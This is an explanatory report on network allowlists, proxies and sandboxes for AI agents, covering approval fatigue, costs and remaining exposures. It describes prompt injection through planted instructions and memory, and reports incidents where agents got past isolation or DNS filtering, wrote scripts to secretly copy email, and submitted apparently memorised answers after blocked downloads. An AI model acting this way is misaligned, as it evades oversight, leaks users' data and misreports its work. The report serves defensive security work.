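When a command in Claude Code is refused network access, Claude may also ask to retry it outside the sandbox, where the allowlist doesn't apply. Approving that permits much more than adding a domain does, so a user who only wants the command to reach one host should add that host to the allowlist instead.

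Administrators can take the decision away from users through managed settings, which an organisation installs on its members' computers and which override the users' own settings. In Claude Code, a setting called `allowManagedDomainsOnly` makes the sandbox use only the organisation's list and refuse other domains without prompting the user. Developers can still get around this restriction by adding a command to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, because Anthropic has no equivalent setting for that list.

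GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced similar controls in April. An organisation's administrators can now set the firewall and the allowlist for all its repositories, and can stop repository administrators from adding domains. By default, repository administrators still control these settings.

Docker's organisation policies replace the rules on a developer's machine, and Docker directs anyone who needs another domain to their administrator. When a domain is blocked, the refusal can include a support message from the organisation. This is useful because a developer who doesn't know whom to ask has a good reason to look for a way around the sandbox.

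The slowest option is a policy file whose changes are reviewed by colleagues, like code, before they take effect. It suits recurring work, because the file can record who asked for each domain and why. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a report on the sandboxes in which DeepSeek trains its agents, describes a related system in which the training software specifies network permissions for each task. A sample policy allows PyPI and denies npm.

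Neither the agent nor a stranger should be able to change the policy file. Claude Code prevents sandboxed commands from editing its settings, but it had a related weakness in how it read them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities that allowed code to run before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code loaded a downloaded project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could start a command. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the settings. An operator can avoid the same problem by keeping network rules outside the project.

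### How reliable is approval at a prompt?

Users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a newer figure of 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful user would have approved those too, so these figures don't prove that people were careless.

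A more informative test used dangerous commands. Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to an account of Anthropic's research on the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and didn't get worse as the session went on.

Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The test also involved commands, not domains, which people may be better or worse at judging. Still, the decline fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts pay less attention to each one.

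Approval fatigue removes much of the benefit of a deterministic filter. The proxy reliably blocks unlisted domains, but if a tired user approves one, the proxy will allow it from then on. An attacker then only needs to get the agent to ask for a domain while the user is clicking through requests.

The sandbox reduces this problem because commands that stay inside its limits can run without a prompt. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. At that rate, 50 prompts in a session would fall to eight. If the number of prompts causes the fatigue, users would then make most of their decisions while still fairly alert. That would help, but even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

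Reducing prompts also requires more configuration. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

Experience doesn't seem to make people check every request. Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approved actions roughly twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study, says new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that interventions increase only slightly with experience. Watching the agent and interrupting it may work well for a coding mistake that develops over several minutes, but it is poor protection against a leak because an upload can finish before anyone reacts.

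Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, and infers that developers study plans but click through individual prompts. If so, it would make sense for an agent's plan to list the domains the agent expects to need, with a reason for each, so the user could judge them together before work begins. People may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, so this idea needs testing.

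Approval requests are harder for users without technical knowledge to judge, however alert they are. Anthropic considers approval workable in Claude Code because most of its users are developers who can read the commands, but users of Cowork, which is for general office work, may not be able to. Anthropic recommends that administrators set a fixed boundary where the typical user lacks the expertise to approve actions. Domains can be just as hard to judge. Someone who recognises pypi.org may not know that PyPI's files come from files.pythonhosted.org, or that anyone can rent space on storage.googleapis.com.

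Software can rule out some of the worst approvals in advance. In Claude Science, Anthropic's research application, members can add domains to the allowlist, but neither members nor administrators can remove entries from the built-in blocklist. The blocklist covers anonymous file-upload and paste services, chat services that accept posts without an account, and services that open a route into a private network. It also covers shared cloud-storage addresses where the customer's name appears only in the path. Members can still add a storage address with the customer's name in the host name, which a filter can tell apart from other customers' addresses.

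### Keeping an addition narrow

After someone decides that a domain meets the trust criteria, they can limit the rule that allows it in several ways. Each leaves gaps, so the limits work best together.

| Limit | Example | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exact host | files.example.com instead of *.example.com | Every function on that host |
| One path | A single project on GitHub | Reading anything that strangers post under that path |
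| Read-only methods | GET, HEAD and OPTIONS | Sending data in the address or headers |
| One program | Only pip and uv can reach PyPI | Anything the agent can do by running those programs |
| One sandbox | A Docker rule that names the sandbox | Misuse by any task in that sandbox |
| Limited time | Access ends when the sandbox stops | Misuse before then |

The default scope is often wider than the task requires. Docker applies a new rule to every sandbox on a machine unless the user names one. In Copilot's firewall, according to GitHub, a rule for a domain also covers its subdomains, while a rule for a full URL covers only that host and path. An administrator who needs only one folder should therefore enter its full URL. To enforce a path or method rule, the proxy must decrypt the traffic.

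NVIDIA gives an example of a per-program rule that lets the package installers pip and uv reach PyPI's two hosts but blocks the agent's own program. This would stop a planted script from contacting PyPI directly, but the agent could still run pip to install a malicious library.

OpenAI lets Codex users restrict requests to the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. Programs use these to fetch a page, get information about it, or list the methods a server accepts. The restriction blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, which programs normally use to upload files and to change or remove records. With this restriction, an agent that can reach a code host would find it much harder to publish a private file there.

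Read-only requests still send data, because the server receives the page's address and the request headers. A program could fit a password in one address or split a longer file across many requests. Some services, such as Google Forms, also accept form answers or perform other actions in response to GET requests.

The remaining risk depends on who can see the requests. If only a trusted owner can see them, a read-only rule leaves an outside attacker with little to collect. If the attacker controls the server or can read its logs, the rule only makes large transfers slower and easier to notice. It also doesn't stop malicious downloads, because they use GET.

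An expiry date is useful because people rarely go back to remove a rule that causes no trouble. If a product has no expiry setting, the operator can record a date beside the rule and delete the rule by hand. *DSec* avoids some of this work by changing a task's network policy as the task moves between stages, so access for one stage doesn't have to continue into the next.

### Meeting the need without a new domain

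Many requests are for software libraries, which a setup phase can install before the agent starts. The operator can then close the network, as in Codex cloud, so that the agent has the libraries but no access to the registries that supplied them.

The setup phase needs protection too. GitHub warns that Copilot's firewall doesn't cover processes started in its setup steps. A malicious library that runs code during installation could therefore contact any server. The operator should keep private files and credentials out of the environment until setup has finished, or give setup its own allowlist. Zarov and colleagues use a separate policy for setup and switch to the agent's policy before the agent runs its first command.

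Libraries can be installed during setup only if someone knew the task would need them. An internal mirror, a copy of a package registry on the organisation's own server, lets the agent install others as it works. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents, describes sandboxes that cannot reach outside sites directly. They can connect only to the training system and to a package proxy that requires authentication.

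A mirror improves security only if the operator also removes the public registry from the allowlist. When a user sets up a Python mirror, Claude Science automatically removes pypi.org, *.pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, but leaves npm, GitHub and the other package sources in place. Anthropic notes that a member can add the removed hosts back unless the organisation manages the list. Claude Science also contacts the mirror directly when it builds an environment, so those downloads won't appear in the organisation's proxy logs.

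Some mirrors fetch a package from the public registry when a user first asks for it. The sandbox can't contact the registry directly, but the mirror passes on the package name, which could carry a small amount of data out of the sandbox. A fixed snapshot of the registry from a particular date avoids this. It also excludes malicious versions published after that date. However, it lacks later security fixes, so someone has to update it. The system in *Beam Model Technical Report* can send package requests to selected snapshots.

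If the agent needs only a single document or dataset, the simplest option is for a person to download the file and put it in the sandbox. This takes a few minutes and leaves the network policy unchanged. The file may still contain planted instructions, but the agent can't send anything out through the site the file came from.

### Learning what a task needs

Finding the right domains can be slow because a program often stops at its first blocked request. The operator allows that domain, runs the program again and only then discovers that it needs another.

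An audit mode can show all the missing domains in one run. The system that Zarov and colleagues built can log the requests a policy would refuse without blocking them. Those rules don't protect an audit run, so it should use invented data and a sandbox without credentials.

Refusal logs are safer because the policy stays in force. Docker's *Monitoring policies* describes a log that lists each blocked host with the sandbox, the reason, the time of the latest attempt and the number of attempts. Copilot puts a warning in the pull request, where people review its proposed changes. According to GitHub, the warning includes the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The command is often more useful than the address because a reviewer can see whether the request came from a package installer or an unfamiliar script.

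OpenShell can also turn refusals into draft rules without the agent's involvement. It groups the refusals by host, port and program, and adds methods and paths where it has recorded them. This saves typing, but the draft needs the same scrutiny as a request from the agent.

An operator who approves everything in the refusal log could let an attacker in. The log records whatever programs tried to do, which may include an upload ordered by planted instructions, so the attacker's server could appear in the same list as the package registry. An allowlist built from the sessions that Zarov and colleagues audited would have let agents keep fetching finished repairs from GitHub.

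The operator can best decide whether to allow a blocked domain by checking which command requested it and which part of the task fails without it. If nothing fails, the domain can stay blocked. The number of attempts is a poor guide, because a harmless program may retry a failed connection hundreds of times, while data theft may need only one connection.

### Reviewing and removing rules

The same logs can help an operator shorten the list. Docker also records allowed requests, showing the number for each host and the time of the latest one. A domain that no sandbox has contacted for months is a good candidate for removal, and if a sandbox still needs it, the next refused request will show that. Frequent use doesn't show that a rule is safe, so busy domains also need periodic review.

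Docker's ordinary log is for live troubleshooting. Docker's *Audit logging* describes a more durable record for security reviews, but this audit log requires a paid subscription and works only while an organisation policy is in force. Smaller teams may need to save their own copies of the ordinary log.

Someone also has to be responsible for each rule. In Copilot's firewall, repository administrators can't delete a domain that the organisation added, even if their project never uses it, so the organisation's owners have to review the organisation's list.

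### A Python project from start to finish

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a Python program that converts invoices into euros. The sandbox contains real invoices, so a leak would be serious. The agent loop runs inside the sandbox, and the allowlist starts with only api.anthropic.com, restricted to the session's own account. The company's proxy decrypts requests, and an administrator decides whether to add domains.

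The first refusal comes when pip tries to download a missing library from pypi.org. Instead of adding pypi.org to the list, the administrator points pip at the company's internal mirror. Allowing PyPI would also have required adding a second host for the files, and anyone can publish a package on PyPI. A company without a mirror could use NVIDIA's rule for pip and uv.

The agent then runs the tests, and one of them requests current exchange rates from rates.example.com. A saved response would be enough for most tests, but this one checks that the program can read the service's current format. The administrator allows GET requests to one path on that exact host, and the proxy attaches the company's key. The service's owner will see the queries, but an outside attacker has no obvious way to see them.

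The third refusal involves an invoice template that the company keeps in a public GitHub project. The agent asks for access to all of GitHub. The administrator rejects this and explains that the task needs only one file, so the agent proposes a rule that allows only GET requests for that file's path. The administrator doesn't copy the template into the sandbox because staff change it often and the tests have to use the latest version. Only staff can edit the project, so the rule doesn't expose the agent to text written by strangers.

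Finally, the program crashes and tries to send an error report to Sentry. The administrator denies the request because the report might contain invoice data and the repair doesn't depend on sending it. Anthropic notes that blocking Claude Science's error-reporting host affects only error reporting. The administrator adds an explicit denial, so that a preset added later can't allow the reports, and turns off reporting in the test settings to keep the log readable.

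The policy now looks like this, in a simplified notation where the first matching line applies:

```
deny    *.sentry.io                 all requests
allow   api.anthropic.com           port 443, session's own account
allow   rates.example.com           GET /v1/latest
allow   raw.githubusercontent.com   GET /our-company/templates/main/invoice.json
mirror  Python packages             packages.our-company.example
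deny    everything else
```

A preset would have worked less well for this project. OpenAI's preset includes PyPI and GitHub but not the exchange-rate service, so the administrator would still have had to add it. Anthropic's longer list for Claude Code on the web included Sentry in July 2026, so the error report could have gone out.

When the repair is finished, the company deletes the sandbox and the two new rules expire with it. If the company later decides to run the tests every night, the administrator can put both rules in a reviewed policy file, with the reason for each and a date to check whether the tests still need them.

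## What does a restrictive policy cost?

When an agent can't reach a site it needs, it may fail the task or spend extra time and money finding another way. Someone also has to answer access requests and keep the list of allowed sites up to date. The most detailed measurements of the effect on agents come from Boundary-Bench, an experiment in which Davidovich and colleagues ran coding agents under three security policies. The only data on staff time come from surveys about ordinary firewalls, so the time needed for agents has to be estimated.

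### Success and cost under three policies

The researchers tested 12 models, each in a fixed agent program, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. Each model attempted all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks three times under each policy, for a total of 9,612 trials.

The "control" policy gave the agent root access, an open network and a writable file system. The "non-root" policy removed only root access. The strictest policy limited the network to the 205-domain list adapted from Anthropic's, made most of the file system read-only and took away further privileges. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one when a command failed with an ordinary error.

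Every pair solved fewer tasks and cost more under the strictest policy than under the control policy:

| Model | Success, control | Success, strictest | Loss in points | Rise in cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 7.1 | 167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | 9.7 | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 67.8% | 11.2 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 63.3% | 11.6 | 33% |
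| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | 12.3 | 35% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 44.2% | 15.4 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 63.3% | 15.7 | 23% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 40.4% | 16.5 | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 54.7% | 17.6 | 47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | 17.6 | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | 18.0 | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | 18.3 | 21.4% |

Grok 4.5 kept the most success but also had by far the largest rise in cost. Luna had the smallest rise in cost but lost almost as much success as Sonnet 5. Results from an open network could therefore lead an organisation to choose a poor model for a restricted network.

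The cost increase also depends on the agent program. Grok 4.5's cost rose by 167% in xAI's own program and by 98% in Codex, but it solved fewer tasks in Codex under every policy.

With only three trials per task, small differences between models may be chance. The losses are also slightly overstated because some of the benchmark's automatic checks looked for finished work only in folders that the policy had made read-only. On one task, building the database program SQLite, the original check passed none of the 36 trials under the strictest policy, while a corrected check passed 80.6% of them. Accomplish AI, the researchers' employer, paid for the experiment.

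### How much of the loss comes from the network

The strictest policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible, but only one because of network limits alone. That task needs a file from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and wasn't on the list. The other six require the agent to write to protected parts of the file system, for example by installing a program in a system folder.

The researchers showed that the remaining 82 tasks could be solved under the strictest policy, using the official solution for 50 and writing their own for the 32 where it no longer worked. Average success on these tasks fell from 72.5% under the control policy to 66.9% without root access and 65.1% under the strictest policy. Losing root access therefore lowered success by 5.6 points, and the network list, the read-only file system and the further privilege limits together lowered it by another 1.8. Four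 of the 12 models did slightly better under the strictest policy than under the non-root one, presumably by chance.

The 1.8 points could overstate the effect of restricting the network, because they include the file restrictions. But they could also understate it because of the order of the tests, since many tasks ran into more than one restriction. Of the 32 official solutions that stopped working, six failed because of the network restrictions alone, 15 because of file or privilege limits alone, and 11 because of both. If an agent had already failed one of those 11 tasks for lack of root access, blocking its downloads too would not have lowered the score further. A fourth policy that restricted only the network would have settled the question, but Davidovich and colleagues didn't include one.

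Most of the increase in Grok 4.5's cost came from the seven impossible tasks. One attempt at all seven cost $1.28 under the control policy and $47.85 under the strictest, because the model kept trying. On the 82 solvable tasks, its cost rose by 68%. Across all 12 models, moving from the non-root policy to the strictest changed the cost of the solvable tasks by −2% to 45%, with a median of about 4%. A spending limit for each task would prevent the largest bills, whichever restriction caused them.

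### What agents do when a domain is blocked

The researchers counted refusals only in trials with complete logs. Under the strictest policy, 500 of the 2,051 trials with complete logs had at least one egress refusal. Those 500 averaged 10.5 refusals each, with a maximum of 171. By contrast, trials that ran into privilege limits averaged 1.4 refusals.

The researchers estimate that 62% of egress refusals were repeated attempts to reach a destination the proxy had already blocked in the same trial. Some of these attempts may have come from package installers, which retry failed connections automatically. The logs don't show whether an installer or the agent made each retry.

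Agents rarely gave up early. On the 82 solvable tasks, they stopped early in 2.4% of runs under the control policy and 2.7% under the strictest. The share of runs that hit the time limit rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Successful runs under the strictest policy used 26% more tokens than successful runs of the same task by the same model under the control policy.

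To find out where the money went, the researchers ran two tasks 100 times each under both the control policy and the strictest one, using GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex. The success rate stayed at about 84% for building CompCert, a C compiler, but fell from 90% to 29% for training an image classifier with Caffe, an old program. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

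The researchers read all 200 runs under the strictest policy and attributed 97% of the extra cost to workarounds. The agent would give up on the blocked route and build its tools from source code or look for substitute data. File and privilege limits also affected both tasks, so blocked domains don't account for all of this work.

A workaround can be what the operator wants. On one statistics task, the proxy blocked requests to the R archive CRAN in 31 of 36 trials, and the agents tried other mirrors until they found the package in an Ubuntu repository on the allowlist. But a workaround can also replace an official source with an unofficial one. Some of the researchers' own solutions took R packages or AI model files from copies on GitHub. The researchers made sure that the files matched the originals, which an agent short of time might not do. Two other solutions depended on the wildcard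 `*.amazonaws.com`, so removing it for safety would probably make some tasks harder.

A blocked download can also lead an agent to submit an answer that isn't based on the data. In the task that needed the Hugging Face file, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset. In 13 trials it submitted the correct number although it couldn't download the data, and the benchmark passed these trials because it checked only the number. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised the answer but can't prove it. When an agent's answer depends on a download, the user should check that the download succeeded.

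The agents in this experiment received only an error with no explanation and had no way to request access to a domain. A proxy that explains its refusals, or a process for requesting access, might prevent many of the retries and workarounds, but Boundary-Bench didn't test either.

### The exposure of a provider-only start

The official solutions to 36 of the 89 tasks (40%) use a total of 30 outside domains. If an operator initially allowed only the provider's domain, agents following the official solutions would have requests refused in those tasks.

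An operator can answer a refusal by adding the domain, and can prevent many refusals by installing libraries during setup, so this figure isn't a failure rate. Some of the downloads are also unnecessary. For example, one task asks the agent to rewrite a program from the old language COBOL, and the official solution installs a COBOL compiler that the final check never uses. The researchers wrote solutions that needed no network for at least four tasks whose official solutions download software. For the remaining 32 or so tasks, someone would probably have to allow a domain or supply a file.

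Agents could also need more access than this estimate suggests, because they don't follow the official solutions and may download tools for some of the 53 tasks that can be done offline.

The researchers tested a list of 205 allowed domains, so their success rates don't show how a provider-only list would perform. Agents got around many refusals by using package archives and code hosts on the list. If only the provider's domain were allowed and nobody added others, agents would lose those substitutes too and would probably fail many more tasks than they did in the experiment.

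The number of requests depends on whether approvals outlast the sandbox. If each approved domain stays on a shared list, the official solutions require at most 30 additions, however often the tasks run. If every rule expires with its sandbox, each run of those 36 tasks requires at least one new approval. Permanent rules save staff time but make the list longer.

Before running any agents, a team can estimate how much a proposed policy would hurt their performance by testing a known working solution under it. In Boundary-Bench, agents lost 15.8 points on the 32 solvable tasks whose official solutions stopped working, but only 2.0 on the 50 whose solutions still worked. A software team could run its existing build and test scripts in the sandbox. If a script fails there, the agent is likely to need something the policy blocks.

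### Staff time and upkeep

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security design for nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company. The agents can run commands and query databases, and a leak could expose patients' records. Each type of agent has its own short allowlist. Research and development agents can reach Anthropic's API, GitHub's API and Linear, a project-management service. Operations agents can reach Anthropic, Slack and Telegram.

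Even lists of three destinations need upkeep. The company enforces them with Kubernetes network rules, so someone has to update the rules when a service's IP addresses change, or install a system that tracks the changes. Developers also need temporary exceptions when they build something that uses a new service, and someone has to remove them afterwards.

The paper appears to contain an example of the problem. Maiti says the agents use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. None of the printed allowlists includes a Bedrock address, so these lists would cut the agents off from their model unless the model requests take another route.

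The company also found that its agents were running different versions of the same software and that security measures were applied unevenly across its machines. It assigned another AI agent to audit the nine machines, which saves staff time. However, the auditor can log in to all nine, and Maiti acknowledges that this makes it the most valuable target for an attacker.

The case is weaker evidence than it appears. The paper's summary presents the allowlists as part of a deployed system, but its table of the company's progress lists them as the target of a migration. The latest version in use filtered DNS lookups instead. Maiti also doesn't report staff hours or the number of requests for new domains.

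Surveys of ordinary firewall work at least give an idea of the scale. Dark Reading's *The State of Firewall Security* (2024) covers 105 managers at companies with 20 or more firewalls. A third said their teams spent more than ten hours a week on change requests, 28% received more than 50 requests a week, and 47% had trouble with redundant or outdated rules. About a third had more than ten service disruptions a year caused by firewall changes, so a mistake in a rule can be a much bigger problem than the time taken to write it.

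Requests can also take a long time to process. Skybox Security's *Network professionals lose nearly half their week to manual tasks* reports that a firewall change in a large organisation goes through an average of eight manual stages, from the first request to the final check. In the same survey, according to ITPro, 40% of respondents said firewall management and network provisioning took up half their working week.

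Both surveys have an obvious bias, because Skybox, which sold software for managing firewalls, and Tufin, which commissioned Dark Reading's survey, had an interest in making manual work look expensive. Neither survey is about AI agents. Letting one sandbox reach a package registry should be simpler than changing a firewall that protects a whole company, provided the organisation doesn't send the request through the same eight stages.

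Delay matters more for an agent that works unattended. If it needs a blocked domain at 2 a.m. and only an administrator can add it, the agent may do nothing useful until an administrator starts work, even though the decision might take only five minutes.

### What endpoint-security software can't see

Isolation can also hide the agent from a company's security team. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to check running programs for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it.

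The cause was the virtual machine in which Claude works. EDR software can tell from outside that it is running, but can't inspect the programs or files inside. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company whose compliance rules require live monitoring of every computer may have to seek an exception or do without the product.

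This loss of visibility comes from the virtual machine, which an allowlist doesn't require. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, runs commands as ordinary processes on the user's computer, where EDR software should still be able to observe them. An egress proxy can also restore some visibility by logging each destination the agent tries to reach, but the log won't show which files a program opened before connecting.

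Isolation seems to add little computing overhead by comparison. Maiti reports that gVisor, the software that isolates the healthcare company's containers, adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files sequentially takes about 20 to 40% longer, but Maiti found no meaningful effect on the agents' response times.

### A monthly estimate

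Suppose a company gives Claude Opus 4.8 1,000 coding tasks a month. At the benchmark's average of $1.39 per task under the control policy, the model would cost about $1,390. The company then adopts a minimal-egress policy with these assumptions:

- One task in ten leads to a request for a domain. This is well below the benchmark's 40% because a setup script installs the common libraries.
- Each request takes 15 minutes of an administrator's time and 15 minutes of a developer's. A team that handled 40 firewall requests in ten hours, which is within the range Dark Reading reports, would also average 15 minutes each.
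- An hour of anyone's time costs $100.
- The restriction causes 18 extra failures, based on the benchmark's 1.8 points, and a developer spends an hour on each.
- The model's cost rises by 33%, as it did for Opus 4.8 under the strictest policy. This is probably too high, because that policy also restricted files and privileges.

| Item | Calculation | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, administrator's time | 100 × 15 minutes | $2,500 |
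| Requests, developers' time | 100 × 15 minutes | $2,500 |
| Extra failures | 18 × 1 hour | $1,800 |
| Upkeep of the list | 8 hours | $800 |
| Extra model use | 1,000 × $1.39 × 33% | $460 |
| Total | | $8,060 |

The policy would cost nearly six times what the model cost without it, and people's time would account for 94% of the total. Some failures may be counted twice, because a request for a domain could prevent them.

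Changing one assumption at a time shows which matters most:

| Assumption | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a request | 2% | $4,100 | 40% | $23,100 |
| Staff time per request, both people | 10 minutes | $4,700 | 60 minutes | $13,100 |
| Extra failures | None | $6,300 | 74 | $13,700 |
| Upkeep | 2 hours | $7,500 | 24 hours | $9,700 |
| Rise in model cost | 4% | $7,700 | 167% | $9,900 |

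The cost depends mostly on the share of tasks that lead to a request. Each extra percentage point means ten more requests and adds $500 a month. Even if the model's cost rose by 167%, as Grok 4.5's did, the increase would be less than the $2,000 a month added by four extra percentage points.

The company could also save money by answering requests faster. If users approved domains at a prompt and each request took one minute, the total would fall to about $3,200. But approval fatigue would make their decisions less reliable, so the policy would protect less. A better setup script or an internal package mirror saves money without that drawback, because it prevents requests.

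The company could measure the most important number in the estimate, the proportion of tasks with at least one request that the policy would refuse, instead of guessing 10%. To do this, it could run a few weeks of typical tasks with invented data in an audit mode like the one Zarov and colleagues built. The log would also show which libraries to add to the setup script first.

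## What does the policy leave exposed?

A sandbox's allowlist controls only connections that start in the sandbox. An agent can still send data through tools that run elsewhere, and it can damage files or write harmful code without connecting to anything. In 2026, agents also reached the internet from sandboxes that their operators believed were closed.

### Routes outside the sandbox

Anthropic warns that connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connectors, keep working when an organisation turns off network access for claude.ai's code sandbox. Their traffic starts in the agent loop or on the vendor's servers, so it never reaches the sandbox's filter.

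An agent with an empty allowlist can still leak a file if it has a connector to the user's email. For example, a document it opens in the sandbox might contain planted instructions to send a confidential file to a stranger. If the agent follows them, it reads the file with an ordinary command, which returns the text to the model. The model then emails the text through the connector, without the sandbox making any outside connection.

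Anthropic's *Security and data handling* breaks down these routes for Claude for Government, a desktop application for US agencies. The application runs commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and runs the agent loop and several other tools directly on that computer.

| Route | Does the allowlist apply? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and package installs in the virtual machine | Yes | Commands see only the attached folders and a few working files |
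| Fetching web pages from the user's computer | Yes, and again after each redirect | Administrators can require approval |
| Web search through Anthropic's service | No | The user approves each query by default |
| Microsoft 365 connector | No | Sending mail and changing calendar events always require approval |
| Connectors that an administrator adds | No | Administrators can require approval or block a tool |

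The page-fetching tool runs outside the virtual machine but still follows the allowlist, so a vendor can apply the same allowlist to tools outside the sandbox. Anthropic hasn't done this for search or connectors. Codex, claude.ai and Claude Code on the web also have at least one route that the sandbox's network rule doesn't cover.

An organisation can get closer to a single policy by using its own proxy. Claude for Government follows the computer's proxy settings for the sandbox, the application and its connectors, so one proxy could apply the same list to all three. Web search would still be an exception, because the proxy could detect a request to Anthropic's service, but that service then contacts the search provider itself. Anthropic reduces this exposure by having Claude rewrite each query in a generic form and show the user the exact text. That should help users catch a confidential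 name, provided they read the query before approving it.

The sandbox's restrictions don't apply to connectors that run directly on the user's computer. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit there, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and sometimes needed to work with other local programs, such as databases. It now treats them like any other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

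The simplest way to find routes that bypass the allowlist is to empty it and try each of the agent's tools with a harmless request. Any tool that still reaches an outside service needs its own rule.

### Harm without a connection

An agent needs write access to edit a user's documents, and the same access lets it ruin them. In Cowork, a compromised Claude could damage anything in the folder the user has attached. Anthropic offers three levels of access to limit this: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. Under the third, an agent could presumably still replace a file's contents with nonsense. Giving the agent a copy of the folder, or keeping a backup it can't reach, would protect against both deletion and overwriting.

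The sandbox's allowlist doesn't apply when the agent's code runs elsewhere. If a developer merges a harmful change the agent wrote, the code may run on the company's servers, which have their own credentials and network access. Some projects also test every proposed change automatically, so the code may run with wider access before anyone has reviewed it. These tests therefore need their own default-deny rule and shouldn't have production credentials.

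On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran them, so there was no connection for a network filter to block. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injection, but wasn't certain. The scripts did no harm, but someone who later ran them without reading them could have leaked the email.

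An agent's memory can also carry an attack from one session to another. Many agents save notes, preferences or project instructions and load them at the start of each session. If someone plants an instruction among them, the agent reads it again every time. Anthropic lists product memory, project instruction files, attached folders and the saved state of scheduled agents among the places this could happen.

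Deleting the sandbox doesn't remove instructions saved in the agent's memory if that memory is stored elsewhere. A later session may also have a longer allowlist, so a saved instruction to send data out that was blocked earlier might then succeed. An operator who widens an agent's network access should first check its memory or start it with an empty one.

Systems with several agents have a similar weakness. One agent may read untrusted web pages and pass a summary to another, so the second agent doesn't see the raw text. But Anthropic warns that if the second agent trusts the summary because it came from another agent, an attacker's instructions may gain authority as they are passed along. This can happen without either agent needing internet access.

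### Missing limits and defeated limits in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 tested network limits at AI companies. All three happened during training or evaluation, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often customers' agents misbehave.

Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models didn't have to defeat a network limit, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Their instructions said they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed that this was false. The false statement probably made matters worse, because the models took the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

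The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover any of the three until late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped it find the problem sooner.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the sandbox allowed access to an internal package service with previously unknown flaws.

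The incident is a warning for anyone who uses an internal package mirror instead of a public registry. OpenAI ran the package service itself, but the service had internet access so that it could download software. An operator should therefore treat a mirror as part of the sandbox's boundary and restrict where it can connect. A fixed snapshot on a server with no internet access is safer still. OpenAI says that with its new controls, compromising a single workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet.

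On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run sent queries to a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of name lookups, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The web proxy had correctly blocked the agent's direct request. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attributed the access to a configuration error. That makes the incident closer to Anthropic's case than to the Hugging Face attack, although the agent did look for a way out. OpenAI afterwards added blocking at two independent layers.

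Testing every route before an agent starts can find a missing or incomplete limit, but it is much less likely to find an unknown flaw in software that the operator has deliberately allowed. To guard against such a flaw, the operator needs another barrier that still works when the first one fails.

### Which controls cover which gaps

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox protects them even if the network filter fails. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, a protected store for passwords and keys, so code in the virtual machine can't read them. The agent may still be able to use an account through a connector without holding its key, so the account needs narrow permissions too.

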